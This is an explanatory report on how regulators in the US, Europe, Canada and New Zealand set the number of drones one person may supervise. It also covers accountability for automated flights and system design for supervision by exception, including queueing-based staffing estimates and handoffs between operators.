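Unmanned Airspace reports that AUVSI asked the FAA for clear thresholds for when a company would no longer qualify for a permit, based on fleet size, the number of flights and how complex they are. A delivery company planning to grow from 90 drones to 110 would want to know about the second set of requirements well before buying the extra 20.

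It is also unclear what would happen to existing approvals. Nilsson expects current waivers and exemptions to continue for a transition period before Part 108 replaces them. According to DLA Piper, the FAA would stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and industry groups found no clear way for existing holders to move to the new system. They asked for a quick way for companies with a good safety record to switch. This would be fair if a company kept the same drones, staffing and routes.

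Pilots' groups call the proposal too loose, and drone companies call it too strict. Both could be right, because pilots compare it with the rules for crewed aviation, while the companies compare it with their own waivers, which the FAA wrote for particular places and equipment. Part 108 could allow a newcomer with no waiver to do much more, while removing some of the permissions that a police force with a generous waiver already has.

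### The timetable

Congress ordered the new rules in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. The law gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and 16 months from publication to issue a final rule (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024, and published its proposal on 7 August 2025, which moved the second deadline to 7 December 2026.

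The first comment period ended on 6 October 2025. The official record lists 1,025,014 comments, but the documents in the file were numbered only up to about 3,100, so bulk submissions probably account for most of the total. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on right of way and the devices that aircraft use to broadcast their position, but not on certificates or staffing. Later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

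The final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026, which reviews major regulations before agencies publish them and can ask for changes. The latest public version is from August 2025, so the final text may differ on any disputed point, including how many drones a coordinator may oversee.

The FAA then missed the December deadline as well, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). AUVSI urged the government to publish the rule and the companion rule on data services because companies had made plans around the date. AOPA had asked the FAA to issue a revised proposal first and take comments on it, which would delay the final rule further. Until the FAA issues the final rule, companies that want to give a pilot more than one drone must rely on waivers and exemptions.

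## How do other regulators set the number of drones per person, and whom do they hold responsible?

Canada limits each pilot to five drones for flights within sight. European authorities approve a number for each company, based on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). In both places a person must be in command of the flight, even if software does all the flying. That person may take the blame for failures that nobody supervising so many drones could have prevented.

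### From risk to requirements in Europe

JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (May 2024) sets out the current international version of SORA, which has ten steps. EASA adopted a European text in September 2025.

A company starts by describing the flights it wants to make (step 1), then works out the risk to people below (step 2). Safeguards can lower the resulting ground class (step 3). The 38-pound delivery drone in the earlier example reached class 5 because most people are indoors, and a parachute with good enough evidence that it works would lower it to class 4.

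The company then rates the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft from a to d (step 4). Crewed aircraft hardly ever fly in airspace rated a, while a drone in airspace rated d would meet them often. The rating depends on the drone's height, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the land below is urban. The company may be able to lower the rating by flying only at certain times or in a smaller area (step 5).

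Step 6 determines how well the company must detect and avoid the aircraft that remain. In class b, the drone may only need to descend quickly to a height where no crewed aircraft should be. Class d requires much more capable equipment.

Observers can also watch the sky for other aircraft. EASA assumes that they can't spot an aircraft more than 2 nautical miles away, and wants their warning to reach the pilot in under 15 seconds. An aircraft at 100 knots covers 2 nautical miles in 72 seconds, so a warning that takes 15 seconds leaves the pilot 57 seconds to act. A pilot who has to move five drones out of its way one at a time has about 11 seconds for each.

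Step 7 combines the ground and air classes into the SAIL, the level that limits how often the company may lose control of a drone.

| Air class | Ground class 1 or 2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air class a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Air class b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Air class c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
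| Air class d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

With its parachute, the delivery drone is rated SAIL III in air class b and SAIL IV in class c. In class d, it is rated SAIL VI no matter how good its parachute is.

The company must also show that its drones are unlikely to stray outside their permitted area (step 8). The standard depends partly on how many people are within three minutes' flight at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometres for a drone that can fly at 30 metres per second. The SAIL sets the standard for 17 safety objectives, including maintenance, crew training and the radio link (step 9). Finally, the company puts its evidence into one file for the national authority (step 10). EASA advises companies to agree the first nine steps with the authority before preparing that file.

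### Where the number of drones comes in

The number of drones per pilot doesn't affect any of these classes. A company with one pilot for 20 drones gets the same SAIL as one with a pilot for each drone, provided the drones, routes and safeguards are the same. This makes sense for a safety target based on deaths per flight hour, but it means the SAIL can't show whether one pilot can cope with 20 drones.

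Companies enter the ratio of pilots to drones on the application form, where EASA gives 1:5 and 3:10 as examples. A company can have more than one drone per pilot only if the drone's flight manual allows it, on the basis that automation reduces the pilot's workload, and only up to the manual's limit. If the authority approves the application, it writes the ratio into the company's authorisation.

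The drone's designer therefore has a lot of influence over the ratio. A company that designs its own drones also writes the flight manual. Up to SAIL III, the designer's own statement can be enough, so an authority that did not look further would be relying on the company's opinion of how many drones its pilots can handle.

Other requirements could show that a proposed number of drones per person is unrealistic. At SAIL II and above, the control screens must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to mistakes. The designer can check this by inspection or analysis at SAIL II and III, but needs demonstrations or simulations from SAIL IV upward.

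SAIL VI is the only level at which EASA expects this evaluation to check that the crew's workload stays acceptable in emergencies as well as in normal flight. The delivery drone at SAIL III or IV would not need that check, although a pilot with many drones is most likely to be overloaded in an emergency. At lower levels, EASA suggests measuring workload with the Bedford Workload Scale, on which crew members rate the tasks in a procedure, but companies don't have to use it.

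If several pilots share a pool of drones, the company must have clear procedures for who is pilot in command in each phase of a flight. SORA also has a safety objective for coordination within a crew. At SAIL III and above, the company has to prove that its coordination procedures work, for example through flight tests or simulation. In Britain, which has its own SORA text, the UK CAA's *OSO 16* applies this objective only when several people are directly involved in the flight. It would therefore cover a team of three pilots with ten drones but not a pilot alone with 20.

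### What European companies do in practice

The typical ratio in Europe is one pilot for four drones, according to Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management. He said some companies have reached one pilot for ten drones beyond visual line of sight. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes the panel of regulators where he gave these figures, held at a NASA research centre in July 2025. The group brings together government, industry and university specialists who want to make shared supervision practical.

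The summary doesn't give the number of companies behind these figures or their safety records. Hately said that the limit depends on the expected workload, including when something goes wrong. If authorities apply this consistently, they already make a check that EASA's text states explicitly only for SAIL VI.

Light shows have much higher ratios in Europe too. Hately described one, approved through SORA, in which two pilots flew 600 drones with four observers and a project manager. That is 300 drones per pilot, or about 86 per crew member.

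Adding people doesn't always help. Hately said that in some operations, going from one operator to two had caused confusion because their roles were less clear. If a drone raises an alert, each operator could assume the other is dealing with it, and neither would respond.

### Fixed limits and special permissions

For ordinary work, excluding light shows, Canada and New Zealand set limits similar to the typical European ratio, but these apply to different kinds of flight.

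| Place | Drones per pilot | Kind of flight |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Typically 4, sometimes 10 | Authorised flights, the higher figure beyond visual line of sight |
| Canada | Up to 5 without special permission | Within visual line of sight |
| New Zealand | Up to 3 | Crop spraying |

Section 901.40 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025) lets a pilot fly up to five drones at a time if the drones stay in sight, the pilot follows the operating manuals, and the maker designed the system to control several drones from one station. This version of the section took effect on 1 April 2025. The regulations require a special flight operations certificate to fly more than five.

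Canada made it easier to fly drones beyond visual line of sight from 4 November 2025. Pilots need a new Level 1 Complex Operations certificate for these lower-risk flights, as Krishna (2025) explains in *Drones and You*. Transport Canada brought in the changes in two phases so that people could train and take the exam before the flights became legal, according to its *2025 Summary of changes to Canada’s drone regulations* (2025).

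The new flights must stay below 122 metres in uncontrolled airspace. They must also stay at least a kilometre from populated areas, although small drones may fly over sparsely populated ones, according to Éducaloi's *New Horizons for Drone Pilots*. The pilot must be at least 18, and the flight requires an operator certificate for the drone system. Flights that meet these conditions no longer need a special certificate, according to sUAS News (2025). The day before the rules took effect, Canada had 115,728 registered drones but had issued only 318 operator certificates, according to Transport Canada (2025).

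The new certificate lets a pilot fly a drone out of sight, but the five-drone allowance still covers only flights in sight. Although the automation may be the same in both cases, a pilot who can see the drones has another way to check what they are doing.

A fixed limit is easy to understand and enforce, but it is the same for very different jobs. Five identical drones spraying one field are probably easier to supervise than five drones inspecting different buildings. A European authority can account for that difference, but it needs good evidence and staff who can judge it. Two national authorities might also approve different ratios for the same system.

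New Zealand lets one person fly up to three crop-spraying drones, the same limit the FAA approved for Hylio. Scott Griffith of New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority told the July 2025 panel that these flights stay close to the ground, seldom go beyond visual line of sight, and rely on automated preparation and alerts. New Zealand also has drone light shows with shared supervision, but Griffith described the country as still at an early stage.

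Its next step, still a proposal in July 2025, would be a trial in controlled airspace under the instrument flight rules that airliners use. Two drones would first follow the same route at different heights and then fly with less sideways distance between them. In another test, one would overtake the other at a different height. In the last, they would fly the same route in opposite directions, again at different heights. New Zealand hopes to try more complex flights and higher ratios later.

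Starting with two drones is sensible because controllers and pilots normally talk by radio under these rules. The m:N Working Group considers this a major obstacle to shared supervision, since a pilot can hold only one conversation at a time. If controllers gave each of ten drones a separate instruction and each exchange took 20 seconds, the pilot would need more than three minutes to answer them all, which could be too slow even if the drones flew themselves perfectly.

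Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC, currently divides drones into three classes by size and flying height. Conrado Klein de Freitas of ANAC told the panel that regulators were discussing replacing these with open, specific and certified categories, based on risk and using SORA. This would bring Brazil closer to Europe, but since SORA's risk classes don't depend on the number of drones, ANAC would still need a way to set the number per person.

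Australia went much further than any of these countries with its limit of 50 drones per Wing pilot, though only for that company's system.

The panel also discussed how the FAA might judge a company's plan under Part 108. Tim Beglau, who helped write the rule, said the agency had reviewed research on how people and systems handle emergencies, how they share information and how closely a person must monitor each drone. The FAA had turned this research into a checklist that it intended to include in Part 108. Publishing the checklist would help companies decide what evidence to collect, but Beglau was speaking before the FAA released its proposal.

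### Who has to answer for a flight?

When software makes most of the decisions, the person with the title of pilot may have little to do with the outcome. At the July 2025 meeting, NASA's Andy Lacher separated three ideas that people often run together:

- **Authority** is the power to give orders or make decisions.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to carry an assigned task through to a successful end.
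- **Accountability** is the obligation to answer for what a responsible person or system did.

Lacher argued that people can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but only a person or a human organisation can be accountable. For example, when a delivery drone's software detects a helicopter and turns away, the software has the authority to change course and the responsibility for keeping clear. If the drone still comes too close, a person or company has to explain why.

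Accountability in this sense is separate from legal liability. A company may have to explain a near miss to the regulator even if nobody has grounds to sue. Lacher also distinguished accountability that laws and regulations spell out, with set consequences, from accountability that people infer from procedures and training. For example, a supervisor who ignores an alert might have to answer to an employer even without breaking a law.

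In a traditional aircraft, the pilot usually has a large share of all three. In EASA's glossary, the pilot in command of a drone is responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. If the drone flies automatically, the pilot does this by monitoring its course and staying able to change it at any time. This reasonably describes someone with one drone, but a person with 50 can't watch 50 courses at once, even with a working "land" button for each drone.

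EASA also notes that high automation may reduce the pilot's workload so much that flights could take place without allowing a pilot to intervene. Nobody could fairly blame such a pilot for failing to intervene, but it is hard to see how the pilot would meet EASA's own definition.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

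A supervisor of 50 drones could easily end up in this position. If the supervisor checks each drone once a minute, each check can last only 1.2 seconds. A drone with the fault that Amazon's had in Oregon would fall to the ground in less than four seconds, most likely while the supervisor was looking at another one. Even a supervisor who was watching it would have no time to do anything useful.

The accident report might still name the supervisor as pilot in command. If an alert had appeared two seconds before impact and the supervisor had acknowledged it 20 seconds later, the log would show a late response, and the company could truthfully report that its procedures required an immediate one. The log would less clearly show that the company had chosen the number of drones, the alert design and the software that failed.

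A supervisor can take the blame without being in a moral crumple zone. The pilot in the Orlando light show put the show in the wrong place before launch and could have corrected it. No alarm alerted the Melbourne crew to the wind speed, so they had a better case for sharing the blame with the software's designers.

People are most at risk of unfair blame when they have the formal power to intervene but no realistic chance to use it. Adding drones makes this more likely, because the supervisor is responsible for every drone but has less time for each one.

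### Does the regulators' answer solve the problem?

Someone asked the panel how to keep people out of the moral crumple zone. The panellists replied that as automation changes people's roles, it also changes their authority and responsibility. They thought the person who put the aircraft in the air and the business running the flights would still be accountable. A company's safety management system would identify who was accountable for what. Griffith expected accountability to shift among the organisations involved as automation increased.

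Holding the company responsible too is important, because the company decides how many drones each person supervises and can change the procedures after an accident. The proposed American rule goes further and gives the company, through its operations supervisor, the main responsibility for safety.

Naming both the person and the company leaves open how they should share the blame. It isn't even clear who "put the aircraft in the air" when a customer's order triggers an automatic launch. It could be the supervisor on duty, the manager who opened the site that morning or the engineer who approved the software.

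The panellists also said that the supervisor must take over when necessary, and so must monitor the drones, understand the situation and be ready to act. They concluded that the human role was not changing much. This is the weakest part of their answer, because a duty to take over is fair only if the supervisor can notice the problem and act in time. With 50 drones that is often impossible, so repeating the duty leaves the supervisor just as exposed to blame.

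Their most practical suggestion was to give supervisors regular tasks to keep them aware of what is happening, and to account for those tasks when setting the number of drones per person. The Wing experiment supports the concern behind this suggestion, since its pilots had so little to do that some rated their workload as too low.

How well it works depends on the task. If a supervisor has to check each drone for ten seconds every five minutes, 50 drones would need 500 seconds of checking every 300 seconds. The supervisor could check at most 30 drones, or 21 if they should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. A regular review of the weather and air traffic would take about as long for 50 drones as for 20 in the same area. It would keep the supervisor alert to dangers that affect the whole fleet, but would do little to help them notice that one drone had begun to vibrate.

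Regular tasks can also create new ways to blame someone. If a supervisor missed a scheduled check shortly before a crash, the company might blame the supervisor even if doing the check could not have prevented the crash.

A fairer system would hold supervisors responsible only for what they can realistically do, such as pausing launches in bad weather or responding to an alert within a time that tests have shown to be achievable. The company would be responsible for the number of drones per person and the procedures, and the designer for faults that leave no time to respond. SORA already takes a step in this direction by requiring, from SAIL III, that the drone system include features that detect human errors or help people recover from them, so designers have to plan for mistakes.

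Investigators could also borrow a standard from the FAA's tests of Wing's Hummingbird, in which Wing had to show that its system works without a pilot of exceptional skill or alertness. After an accident, they could ask whether an ordinary supervisor with the same number of drones, the same screen and the same other demands would have prevented it. If not, disciplining the supervisor would leave the cause in place for the next person on shift.

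Unfair blame can also discourage people from reporting problems. Lacher pointed to aviation's "just culture", in which people try to find out why things went wrong and to build trust among those involved. A supervisor who expects punishment has a reason not to report a near miss that nobody else saw. Regulators would then lose some of the information they need to judge whether 1:10, or any other ratio, is safe.

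## How are systems designed so that a few people can step in?

The usual design is supervision by exception, in which drones fly their routes and handle common faults themselves, and a person acts only when the software can't resolve a problem. One person can then supervise many drones, as long as few need help at once. The design also has to keep each drone safe until a person is free, and sometimes without any human help.

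### Leaving routine flight to software

The NASA-sponsored m:N Working Group now calls itself the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026). Its five subgroups study exceptions, small drones, crew roles and handoffs, ways to test shared supervision, and flights in shared airspace.

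The subgroup on exceptions writes the staffing ratio as m:E:N, where E stands for the exceptions that affect people's workload. Aptima, the research company that runs the group's meetings, reports in its *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) that the subgroup has sorted exceptions by seven characteristics and is preparing simulations of how they pile up on one person. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2026) explains that a company could run such simulations thousands of times before it applies for FAA certification.

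In simulations at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, operators supervised several aircraft and then looked at still images of a screen showing ten. They said they would need more automation for routine flying so that they could deal with emergencies, Aerospace America reports. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would change the task so much that it would probably need a new display. An audience member took this as a limit of four aircraft per person, but Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the results might not apply to every kind of flight.

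Operators want to automate some tasks more than others. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten experienced drone operators videos of simulated deliveries. The operators rated who should do each task, from 0 for a person only to 100 for automation only. Takeoff and cruise averaged 84, as did the return flight. The delivery, which included checking that it was safe to hover, averaged 66, too close to the neutral score of 50 for such a small group to show a clear preference.

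Operators who trusted the automation more also wanted it to do more of the flying and delivering. Their workload ratings did not predict their choices, but they only watched videos, so they may not have felt how hard the work would be. If trust also shapes these choices in practice, an operator who distrusts the software may keep doing tasks that the company's staffing plan assigns to the software.

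With enough drones, people start to supervise by exception whether or not anyone planned it. In the *FleetScape* tests, pilots kept their situation awareness with five to ten drones but mostly reacted to alerts when they had more. A missed alert is more serious then, because the pilot has stopped looking for problems independently.

A person who concentrates on one problem can also lose track of the rest. *FleetScape* lets a pilot fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue their work, hold position or return home. An early version zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom.

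### What a drone can do while it waits

Each contingency behaviour depends on some part of the drone still working.

| Behaviour | What it needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Battery power and a reliable position | In strong wind, or when another aircraft is approaching |
| Return to base | A clear route and enough battery to get home | When there is an obstacle on the route, or too many drones arrive together |
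| Land nearby | A clear place to land | Over roads, water or people |
| Release a parachute | Enough height for the parachute to open | When the parachute is damaged, or wind carries the drone towards people |

Holding position gives a person time to choose, but it drains the battery, which gradually rules out the other options. A parachute leaves almost no choice about where the drone lands, so it makes most sense when the drone can no longer fly under control.

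The right behaviour also depends on where the drone is. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes search drones that return to their launch point when the battery runs low or the signal disappears. An operating company can instead set them to land at the nearest prepared pad, which is clearly better for a drone that is six miles from base with enough battery for five.

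If the link fails, only the protections on board remain. The drone can still follow a stored route, stay inside a virtual fence and land at a stored location. It can avoid other aircraft only if it carries equipment that detects them and software that responds to them. If the company relies on a pilot watching a traffic display, the drone loses that protection for the whole flight home.

A drone whose request for help is queued behind another has a working link but nobody available to help it, so it needs nearly the same protection as a drone with no link.

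A network failure could cut off 50 drones at once, and all might then return to the same base. If the base can receive one every 30 seconds, the last would land about 25 minutes after the first, and some could run out of power while they waited. The company could avoid this by giving the drones different landing places, or enough spare battery to wait their turn.

### Pausing the whole fleet

A fleet-wide pause lets an operator respond to a shared danger with one decision. It can mean stopping new launches, telling drones in the air to hold, or recalling them all, which *FleetScape* also allows. Stopping launches is the safest of these because it doesn't change any flight in progress, but it doesn't help a drone that is already flying towards a crane.

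The company can decide in advance when to stop a flight. On NASA Langley's test range, crews abort if another aircraft flying below 1,400 feet comes within 3 nautical miles, according to NASA. Between 3 and 5 nautical miles, the decision depends on which way the aircraft is heading. The crew has about two minutes' warning if the aircraft is flying at 120 knots.

A fixed abort distance saves an operator from judging an approaching aircraft under pressure, but it also causes aborts when the aircraft was never going to come closer. NASA makes an exception for aircraft circling the neighbouring airfield while the range safety officer listens to that airfield's control tower. A delivery company near a busy airfield would probably need similar exceptions, or its flights would be paused for much of the day.

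### Which request comes first?

An operator who hears too many alarms starts to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes alerts that become stronger in steps. As a measurement nears its limit, the screen shows a silent yellow warning. When the measurement passes the limit, the warning turns red and a chime sounds once. If the measurement stays too high for ten seconds, a prompt starts to flash.

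Ten seconds may be fine when the worst outcome is a frightened animal, but a delivery drone at 60 miles an hour covers about 270 metres in that time, so an alert about a nearby aircraft should start at the strongest level.

Software should rank drones' requests for help by how soon harm could occur and how serious it would be, rather than by when they arrived. Suppose one drone finds its landing place blocked but has enough battery for another 15 minutes. A minute later, a second drone detects a helicopter that will reach it in 90 seconds. An operator who takes the requests in order and spends four minutes on the first will be too late for the second.

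The system also has to consider whether the operator can change the outcome. A drone already descending under its parachute is in serious trouble, but the operator can no longer steer it. A colleague can call the emergency services or send someone to collect it while the operator turns to a drone they can still help.

Systems should group requests that have the same cause. If 30 drones report that they can't hold position, one message about strong wind, which the Melbourne crew didn't have, is more useful than 30 about position.

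### A staffing calculation for 50 drones

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long drones would wait for help. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applied it to radio calls, using recordings from an earlier simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each managed 4 or 12 air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilots had to call air traffic control at set points along the route, and each call averaged about 14 seconds.

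Suppose requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, and a person can complete μ of them per hour. The person is busy for a share λ ÷ μ of the time. If the time needed for each request also varies at random, the average wait is:

wait = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ))

The wait for a pilot grows much faster than the number of aircraft. In Saephan and Sadler's calculations, going from 4 aircraft to 12 triples the number of calls but raises the average wait from 6 seconds to 56. The pilot is busy 28 per cent of the time with 4 aircraft and 80 per cent with 12. Earlier studies found that people perform worse when they are busy less than 40 or more than 70 per cent of the time, and the pilot stays within that range with 6 to 10 aircraft. These results are optimistic because the model leaves out the time a pilot needs to switch attention between calls.

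The same method works for delivery drones. Suppose one person supervises 50 drones in the air, each needs help once per 20 flight hours, and each request takes 4 minutes. The fleet then sends 2.5 requests an hour. The chance that another request arrives while the person is handling one is:

1 − e^(−2.5 × 4/60) = 1 − e^(−0.167) ≈ 0.15

This is about 15 per cent. By the formula above, the average wait is 48 seconds, and most requests don't wait at all. The person is busy for only ten minutes in every hour.

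If this person supervised 210 drones, they would be busy 70 per cent of the time, which is still within the recommended range. But the average wait would be more than nine minutes, which could be too long for a drone with a low battery. Before assigning more drones to one person, the company therefore needs to know how long its drones can safely wait, as well as how busy its staff are.

If a gust front reaches all 50 drones at once and each needs the usual 4 minutes of help, that makes 200 minutes of work. With one person doing it all, the drones would wait 98 minutes on average and the last would wait more than three hours, far longer than any of them could stay in the air on a delivery battery. Five people would still need 40 minutes. To finish in about ten minutes, the company would need 20 people.

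The average request rate barely reflects this. If such a gust front arrives once in 1,000 hours of operation, it causes about 50 of the roughly 2,500 requests in that time, or 2 per cent. In theory, those 50 requests add up to about 82 hours of waiting, compared with about 33 hours for all the others.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is therefore that requests arrive independently. If they arrived together, the company would need 20 people instead of one. The length of each request matters much less. If requests took five minutes instead of four, the person would be busy 21 per cent of the time instead of 17, and the staffing plan would hardly change.

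Requests can also bunch together without any shared fault. In some of Saephan and Sadler's simulations, pilots who were less busy overall had longer peak queues because several aircraft happened to reach their calling points at the same time.

No delivery company could afford to keep 20 people on standby for a gust front, so software has to handle most of the drones. If 45 of the 50 drones can find a safe place to land by themselves, the other five need 20 minutes of help in total, which two or three people could provide in about ten minutes. An operator could also divert the whole fleet with one command if the company had prepared enough landing places.

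### Handing a drone to someone else

When one drone needs several minutes of attention, an operator can pass either that drone or the others to a colleague. NASA Langley plans to hand the "unhealthy" aircraft to one person, who can concentrate on making it safe. According to Aptima's 2025 summary, the plan also accounts for whether the operator could fix the problem quickly or would need a long time.

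Most pilots in another NASA study wanted to do the opposite: they usually preferred to keep the faulty aircraft and hand over a normal one, because a colleague would need longer to understand an abnormal flight. *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, by Wolter and Davikoff, describes eight days of online discussions in May 2022 with the 13 specialists from the cargo-drone study mentioned earlier. Only two of the 25 scenarios were about handoffs, but the subject came up in nearly all of them. The pilots made an exception when the normal aircraft was in busy airspace near a large airport. A pilot might then keep that aircraft and hand over a faulty one that was cruising somewhere quieter.

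The number of aircraft helps to explain the disagreement. The specialists discussed pilots with two to five large aircraft, so a pilot who kept the faulty one would hand off at most four. A pilot with 50 delivery drones would have to hand off 49, which would take almost 25 minutes at 30 seconds each, unless a colleague could accept the whole group at once. Langley's plan is more practical for a large fleet, but neither kind of handoff is quick enough if a fault needs action within seconds.

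The specialists wanted the new pilot to know the area and have time for another aircraft. They suggested seating pilots in "pods", each responsible for one region, so that colleagues would already know the local traffic and weather. Software could track each pilot's workload and list the best candidates, who could review the flight before accepting it.

A pod works well for a single fault but badly in a storm, because everyone in it would be dealing with the same weather and nobody would have time to help. Pilots in another region might be free but would know less about the area. The specialists showed little support for keeping pilots on standby because it would be an inefficient use of staff, but without spare pilots, a company has nobody to accept a handoff when the others are all busy.

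For planned handoffs, the specialists preferred quiet moments, such as just before an aircraft reaches the next air traffic sector and its pilot first calls the new controller. They wanted software to fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, height, speed, clearances, nearby traffic and any faults. The new pilot would still check each item. Some also suggested that pilots keep running notes during the flight. For a faulty delivery drone, the most useful notes would record which commands the first operator had tried and what the drone would do next if nobody intervened.

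Sometimes an operator can share the work while continuing to supervise the flight. For example, a colleague could take over the radio or call the fire service.

Any of these arrangements can cause the confusion that some European companies found when they added a second operator without clear roles. The two operators might even send conflicting commands. It is probably safest for the first operator to stay in command until the second explicitly accepts command, and for both screens to show the current commander's name. Wolter and Davikoff's specialists could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass, so a company would also need to settle that with its regulator before an accident happens.

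### Displays that explain a drone's decisions

An operator who joins a flight late needs to know why the drone is behaving the way it is. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested displays that explain this, for example by reporting that a drone has slowed down because its camera detected mist. Seven people with drone experience each watched five videos of simulated searches, and 78 people recruited online watched one video each. The videos were about 90 seconds long, and in three of them a drone misread its surroundings.

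In one of these videos, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts believed that someone was there. The online participants understood 23 per cent of what was happening, compared with 62.5 per cent in a video where a drone correctly reported mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that explanations make automation bias worse, because it had no videos without explanations for comparison. Many of the online participants who saw the false detection also had trouble recognising objects in the drone's video. They may have believed the explanation because they couldn't see the objects well enough to reject it.

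The experiment gives better evidence about how much to explain. In two similar videos, one drone correctly detected a person while another wrongly reported mist. With a short message next to each drone, 64 per cent of the online participants were aware of both reports, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. Participants often complained that things happened too fast.

An operator can know what a drone has reported without knowing whether it is true. Only two of the seven experts noticed the false report of mist when the explanations were short, and only about a fifth of the online participants said they had looked at both drones' video. A useful display would therefore put a short message beside the picture that supports it, so that the operator can check the claim without searching the screen.

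The display gave a detailed explanation only when the software had low confidence in its decision. This saves the operator time, but the operator then gives the least attention to mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

Requests for help were easier to notice than mistakes. When a drone could not return home safely, the screen flashed a message that the drone needed human control. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. They were watching a recording, so the experiment did not test whether they could have landed the drone.

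### Software that supervises groups of aircraft

Another way to reduce the operator's work is to put software between the operator and the individual drones. The operator sets goals and limits for a group, and the software assigns tasks to each drone. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the company MSBAI. One layer plans the mission, another turns the plan into movements, and a third carries them out. Separate rules can reject a plan, for instance if too few aircraft still have a radio connection.

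The company tested the aircraft part of the system only in simulation, in a military setting with an opposing force, jammed radios and lost satellite navigation. A mission counted as a success if at least half of the aircraft reached their target area. The software succeeded in 48 per cent of 256 new scenarios and 43 per cent of a second set. The company also simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but only to measure computing speed. Nobody supervised the aircraft in any of these tests, so the results don't show that one person could manage 200.

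A later comparison shows why a high success rate isn't enough. After more training, the success rate rose from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share of scenarios with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. The software weighed a penalty for getting too close to another aircraft against other goals, so it could accept more risk to improve the mission.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that learned software should propose actions and independent checks should decide whether they are safe. They say the prototype does not yet handle the distance between aircraft this way, but they plan to make it a fixed limit that a separate system checks. A civil delivery fleet would need such a limit from the start, because faster delivery does not justify a collision over a street.

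### Raising the ratio in stages

Regulators and researchers have several ways to move from one drone per person to many. According to Aptima's 2025 summary, Transport Canada starts with research, gives special approvals to some companies, turns what they learn into standard procedures and then writes general rules. New Zealand's proposed trial would keep the number of drones per person at two and make the flights harder. Langley's plan compares the equipment, team structure, communications and emergency procedures needed when one person operates one drone, one person operates many, and several people share many, so that other operating companies can take it to their own safety reviewers.

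| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate first | Can repeat rare combinations of faults thousands of times | Leaves out problems that the designers didn't think of |
| Approve a few companies first | Produces evidence from real flights | May go months without a serious test |
| Keep the number fixed and make flights harder | Shows how aircraft affect each other | Says little about supervising a larger fleet |
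| Change the ratio during a flight | Adjusts the workload to current conditions | Needs spare staff and reliable handoffs |

These approaches work best together. A company could use simulations to find dangerous combinations, then add drones in small steps on real flights. Before each step, it could check that no request had gone unanswered for longer than the drones can safely wait, and send the operator several practice requests at the same time.

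Flight hours alone are a poor measure of when to take the next step. The fleet of 50 drones in the staffing example would produce about 100 ordinary requests in 40 hours, enough to estimate how long they take to handle. But if a gust front arrives once every 1,000 hours on average and the drones fly ten hours a day, a 30-day trial has about a 26 per cent chance of including one. The company would need a longer trial or a realistic simulation of a gust front before it could rely on the higher ratio.

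The company also needs to define when to reduce the ratio again. Some reductions would be temporary, prompted by a forecast of strong wind, unusually heavy air traffic, a weak radio network or an absent colleague. Others would last until someone had investigated the cause, such as an unexplained crash, a major software update or a run of requests that took longer than expected.

Setting these conditions in advance is better than waiting for an operator to ask for help, because an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask or may not realise that they have missed anything. Wolter and Davikoff's specialists suggested that dispatchers look ahead at weather, traffic and runway closures, so that pilots could hand over aircraft before they had too many.

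When flights are short, the company can often reduce the number of drones per operator by stopping launches, without handing any drones to another operator. If 50 drones are on 12-minute flights with evenly spaced launches, about 25 will still be in the air six minutes after launches stop, and none after 12. A large cargo drone may have hours left to fly, so its operator needs a colleague who can take over or an airport where it can land early.
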